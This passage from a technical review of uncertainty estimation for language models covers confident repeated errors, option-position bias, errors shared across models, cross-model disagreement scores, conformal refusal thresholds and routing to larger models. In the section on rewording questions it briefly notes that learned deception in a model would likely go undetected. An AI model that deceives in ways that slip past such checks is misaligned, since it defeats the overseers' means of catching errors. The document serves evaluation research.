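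Many of the confident errors recurred when other participants asked the same questions with their own prompts. An error counted as confident if the samples had high agreement and no more than 30% of them were right. For 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got a confident error, and for 50%, at least one participant did. On average, only 2.5 participants ran each question under the same conditions, so the fact that all of them got a confident error is often weak evidence that it would recur. Confident errors on AIME were often more varied, with no single wrong number that came up each time.

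The participants did not record which versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with fixed versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82), and both were right on 48% of questions. This supports the finding of overconfidence, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference in rank correlation.

The main study did not include models trained to reason at length. Del and colleagues found that agreement among such models' samples predicted correctness on AIME with an average AUROC of 0.90, so the audit's weak correlations may not apply to them. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key. A model that confidently gives the correct answer to a question with a wrong key counts as confidently wrong, which makes the 48% figure too high by an unknown amount.

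### Agreement on a letter

In a multiple-choice test, samples can agree on a letter because of an option's position in the list. To test this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, 12 with each letter as the right answer, and drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and in each of two random orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

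After shuffling, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The uncertainty ranges overlap. A fixed tendency to avoid D does not readily explain the drop. The right answers were evenly spread across the four letters in the original order, so that tendency should reduce accuracy about as much before shuffling as after it.

Shuffling the options before every sample, and then grouping answers by content instead of letter, would remove false confidence caused by the options' positions. Suppose a model always picks the first of four options. With a fixed order, its agreement share is 1. With ten random orders, its choices spread across the four answers and the share averages 0.42, the same as for random guessing. A model that picks the right answer wherever it appears keeps its high share, but so does a model that has learned a false statement and picks it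 every time.

### Errors shared with Claude models

The audit also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate overall, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. As with GPT-4.1, the model whose samples agreed most was not the most accurate.

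On the 46 questions that GPT-4.1 had also answered, GPT-4.1 and the Claude models often chose the same wrong option:

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preferences among the letters. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong, including one where they all answered D and the answer key listed B. Shared misconceptions or mistakes in the key could explain this pattern. The comparison is rough because Ding could not set the temperature of the Claude models or stop them from reasoning internally before they answered.

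### The clustering critique

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem extends beyond a few difficult cases. They describe most uncertainty methods for language models as unsupervised clustering, which groups data by similarity without using correct labels. Statisticians can measure how compact and well separated the clusters are, but these measures do not show whether the clusters match anything in the world. Semantic entropy likewise measures how a model's answers divide into groups, without checking the answers against the facts.

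This accurately describes semantic entropy and scores based on graphs of similar answers, but it is less convincing for P(True), which Chen and colleagues also include. Their evidence is a plot of a model's hidden states in which answers with high and low P(True) form separate regions. But the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so some separation is likely whether or not the score tracks correctness. P(True) also did better than chance on the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected.

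Chen and colleagues also report that methods differ in which questions they rate as uncertain. They compared the most uncertain 10% of questions according to semantic entropy, a graph-based score and P(True). Their figures imply that any two of these lists had between 15% and 37% of their questions in common, whereas random lists would share 10%. This low overlap is a good reason not to treat the scores as interchangeable, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they all measure the same thing.

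Chen and colleagues reject the objection that an uncertainty score should describe the model's belief, and so indicate high confidence when the model firmly holds a false one. They argue that such a score is of little use for safety, and that researchers already judge these scores by whether they predict correctness. They also reject the objection that agreement predicts correctness well enough on standard tests, arguing that a high AUROC can come mostly from easy cases and hide the confident errors that do the most harm.

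A stricter proposed test allows false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers and counts the errors a score still catches. Semantic entropy cannot catch a unanimous error under this rule, because any cut-off that flags it also flags every unanimous right answer.

Despite this critique, a clustering score can still predict correctness if right answers tend to form large groups and wrong ones tend to scatter. This pattern was common enough in the 2024 experiments for semantic entropy to beat a classifier trained on correctness labels. Even a partial signal helps a system that would otherwise accept every answer. How much it helps depends on the proportion of errors that are arbitrary, which differs between models and subjects and can't be determined from the score.

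### Comparing different models

If two models make different consistent errors, comparing their answers can reveal mistakes that neither model's own samples expose. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, define a score for a group of K models called Collaborative Entropy. They sort all the models' answers into one set of meaning groups and calculate

CoE = (1/K) Σ SEᵢ + Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where SEᵢ is the semantic entropy of model i, pᵢ is its distribution over the meaning groups, wᵢ is its weight, and p̄ is the weighted average of the distributions. The KL divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p̄) over the groups, measures how far one model's distribution is from the average, and it is zero when they are identical.

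Suppose we ask three equally weighted models for the capital of Australia. Two say Sydney in every sample, and one says Canberra in every sample. Each model's semantic entropy is zero. The average distribution is two thirds Sydney and one third Canberra, so the models' divergences from it are 0.41, 0.41 and 1.10, and the score is their average, 0.64. With equal weights, Collaborative Entropy is the semantic entropy of the averaged distribution. Splitting it into two terms shows whether the uncertainty lies within the models or between them.

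On 200 TriviaQA questions, Collaborative Entropy had an AUROC of 0.683 with two models and 0.772 with three, compared with 0.670 and 0.687 for the models' average semantic entropy. The gain with three models did not make refusal more effective, since the AURAC was 0.121 for Collaborative Entropy and 0.123 for average semantic entropy. Small differences in these results also mean little. For three models, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.673 for the first term of the Collaborative Entropy formula and 0.687 for average semantic entropy, although the two quantities should be equal.

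Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) score one model's answers by comparing them with other models' answers in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. To measure disagreement, they take the average similarity among the model's own answers and subtract the average similarity between those answers and the other models' answers. If these averages are 1 and 0.4, the disagreement is 0.6. They add the disagreement to the model's own uncertainty to get the total score.

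The experiments used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, with two answers drawn from each model instead of ten from one. The total score generally ranked right and wrong answers better than the single-model score with the same number of samples. Disagreement between models was most useful when a model's own samples agreed. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, the models disagreed clearly more on wrong answers than on right ones. The method worked best on tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

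A second model can also assess an answer without generating its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability another model assigns to the answer's tokens, a method that needs no repeated sampling. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on the second model's hidden states as it processed the answer. A larger model from a different family helped most. When Llama 3.1 70B checked consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.879.

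All these methods fail if the models share the error. Collaborative Entropy is zero when every model always gives the same answer, so if all three models had always said Sydney, the score would have indicated complete certainty. The measured rate of shared errors depends heavily on how researchers count them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The second figure excludes every model that answered correctly, and it comes from multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers to pick from.

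On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model to trust. Adding more models therefore does little to improve a vote's accuracy if the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

Better models may also make less independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, as were models of similar size or from the same developer. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

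It may be possible to choose models that fail together less often. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their responses to 100 open-ended prompts. If two texts take much less space when compressed together than separately, they share patterns. After correcting for the mix of characters, they measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. When pairs were grouped by similarity in meaning instead, the corresponding averages were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. Even the pairs with the least similar text patterns shared errors more often than chance.

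### Rewording the question and using token probabilities

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on irrelevant details of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues mention this only as a possible extension of semantic entropy. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question is a simple version. Reflecting a puzzle can also change a model's usual answer, as it did with the earlier Minesweeper and Sudoku boards. If one phrase caused the model to misread the question, a clearer wording might lead to a different answer and expose the misreading.

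Rewording the question is unlikely to expose a misconception, since a model that has learned a false date will probably repeat it in response to any version. Learned deception should also go undetected unless it depends on particular wording. Rewording can also cause false alarms, because a small change in phrasing may change the question's meaning.

Token probabilities can distinguish between questions on which all the samples agree. Pishehvar and colleagues compared token confidence with semantic entropy, using Gemma 3 1B on 250 GSM8K problems. Semantic entropy predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for token confidence and 0.852 for the two combined. On simple arithmetic problems that the researchers generated, token confidence did worse than chance.

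On consistent errors, token probability averaged only 0.56 in the tests by Tan and colleagues. Semantic Energy is also weak when all the samples agree, as its earlier results showed. These signals may catch a repeated error if the model gives some of its tokens lower probability, but they miss errors whose tokens all get high probability, as is likely with a well-learned misconception.

### Refusing to answer, with conformal thresholds

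A system that refuses to answer when uncertainty is high needs a cut-off. Conformal prediction chooses one using a calibration set of questions with known answers, and its guarantee holds if new questions come from the same distribution. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) apply this to semantic entropy in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*. They group answers by embeddings, calculate an entropy between 0 and 1, and raise it when the largest group looks small or loosely connected. For a tolerance of 10%, they set the cut-off so that about 90% of the correct answers in the calibration set fall below it.

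In their example, nine of ten samples say that the capital of Australia is Sydney and one says Canberra. The entropy is 0.55, below the cut-off of 0.58, so the system would answer Sydney. The adjustment raises the score to 0.62, and the system refuses. If all ten samples had said Sydney, there would be one group and the entropy would be zero. The adjusted score is

û = λu / (1 + (λ − 1)u)

where u is the original score and λ lies between 1 and 2. When u is zero, û is zero for any λ, so the system gives the wrong answer. Karimi and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.3, which makes unanimous samples more common.

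The abstract describes the guarantee as a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, but the theorem proves that the system accepts at least 90% of correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and the system accepts 540 of those, the minimum 90%. If it also accepts 100 wrong answers on which the samples agree and 50 other wrong answers, 22% of the accepted answers are wrong, although the guarantee holds.

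In the experiments, the method accepted 75.8% of questions at the 10% tolerance, and 8.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. This is a good result on those questions, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The researchers also judged correctness by embedding similarity, which can make an embedding-based score look better than it is, as with SINdex.

Chen and colleagues recommend conformal prediction for a different purpose, which is testing confidence scores. Conformal prediction can use a score to build a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A score that is often confident in wrong answers will need larger sets, so set size is a useful test of the score when all possible answers are known in advance. Karimi and colleagues build their sets only from sampled answers, so if every sample is wrong, no cut-off can bring the right answer into the set.

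### Sending uncertain questions to another model

Low agreement can also trigger a switch to a more expensive model. In the audit, this routing reached a majority accuracy of at most 36% on GPQA, compared with 34% for random routing and 40% for always using GPT-4.1 mini. Routing failed because it sent the hard questions to GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate and scored 33% when used for every question. Even a perfect choice among the models would have reached only 44%.

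Pishehvar and colleagues had better results on GSM8K, where the larger model was clearly stronger. Gemma 3 1B solved 37.2% of the problems and Gemma 3 12B solved 48.4%. Sending the 56% of problems with the highest semantic entropy to the larger model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when they chose the same number of problems at random. The two models together did better than the larger model alone because they kept some of the smaller model's correct answers to problems that the larger model got wrong.

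Sampling made this more expensive than always using the larger model. If one answer from the larger model costs γ times as much as one from the smaller, k samples per question and an escalation rate of r cost k + rγ. This is less than γ only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples per question and 56% of questions escalated, routing breaks even only if the larger model uses about 23 times as much compute per answer as the smaller one. The researchers estimated the ratio at 12 from the models' sizes, so routing used 16.7 units of compute per question, against 12 for the larger model alone. With five samples, the AUROC for detecting the smaller model's errors was almost unchanged (0.865, against 0.862 with ten in the same experiment), and some cut-offs matched or exceeded the larger model's accuracy using 9.8 to 11.6 units.

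A second check is whether entropy adds information beyond the visible difficulty of the question. On the generated arithmetic problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.830, but a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations scored 0.839 without using a model. On GSM8K, entropy scored 0.871 and a difficulty measure based on the number of steps in the reference solution scored 0.649, so entropy did contain information about the particular problem on that dataset.

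High entropy also does not show that the larger model will do better. On GSM8K, entropy predicted the smaller model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but it predicted whether switching models would correct them with an AUROC of only 0.734. On PopQA, which asks about facts of varying obscurity, both models often lacked the necessary knowledge, so switching could help little. Routing also misses consistent errors, because the answers look certain and the system never passes those questions to the larger model.

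### Stopping early

Agreement is more reliable for deciding when to stop sampling. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* simulated a rule that stops once the samples reach a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, a 60% reduction, and the majority answer was wrong just as often, 60.3% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini with a chain of thought, the rule used 82% fewer samples.

The rule works despite consistent errors because it only has to predict which answer would win after 50 samples. A wrong answer that dominates the first few samples will usually win the full vote too. Stopping early then gives the same wrong answer with less computation.
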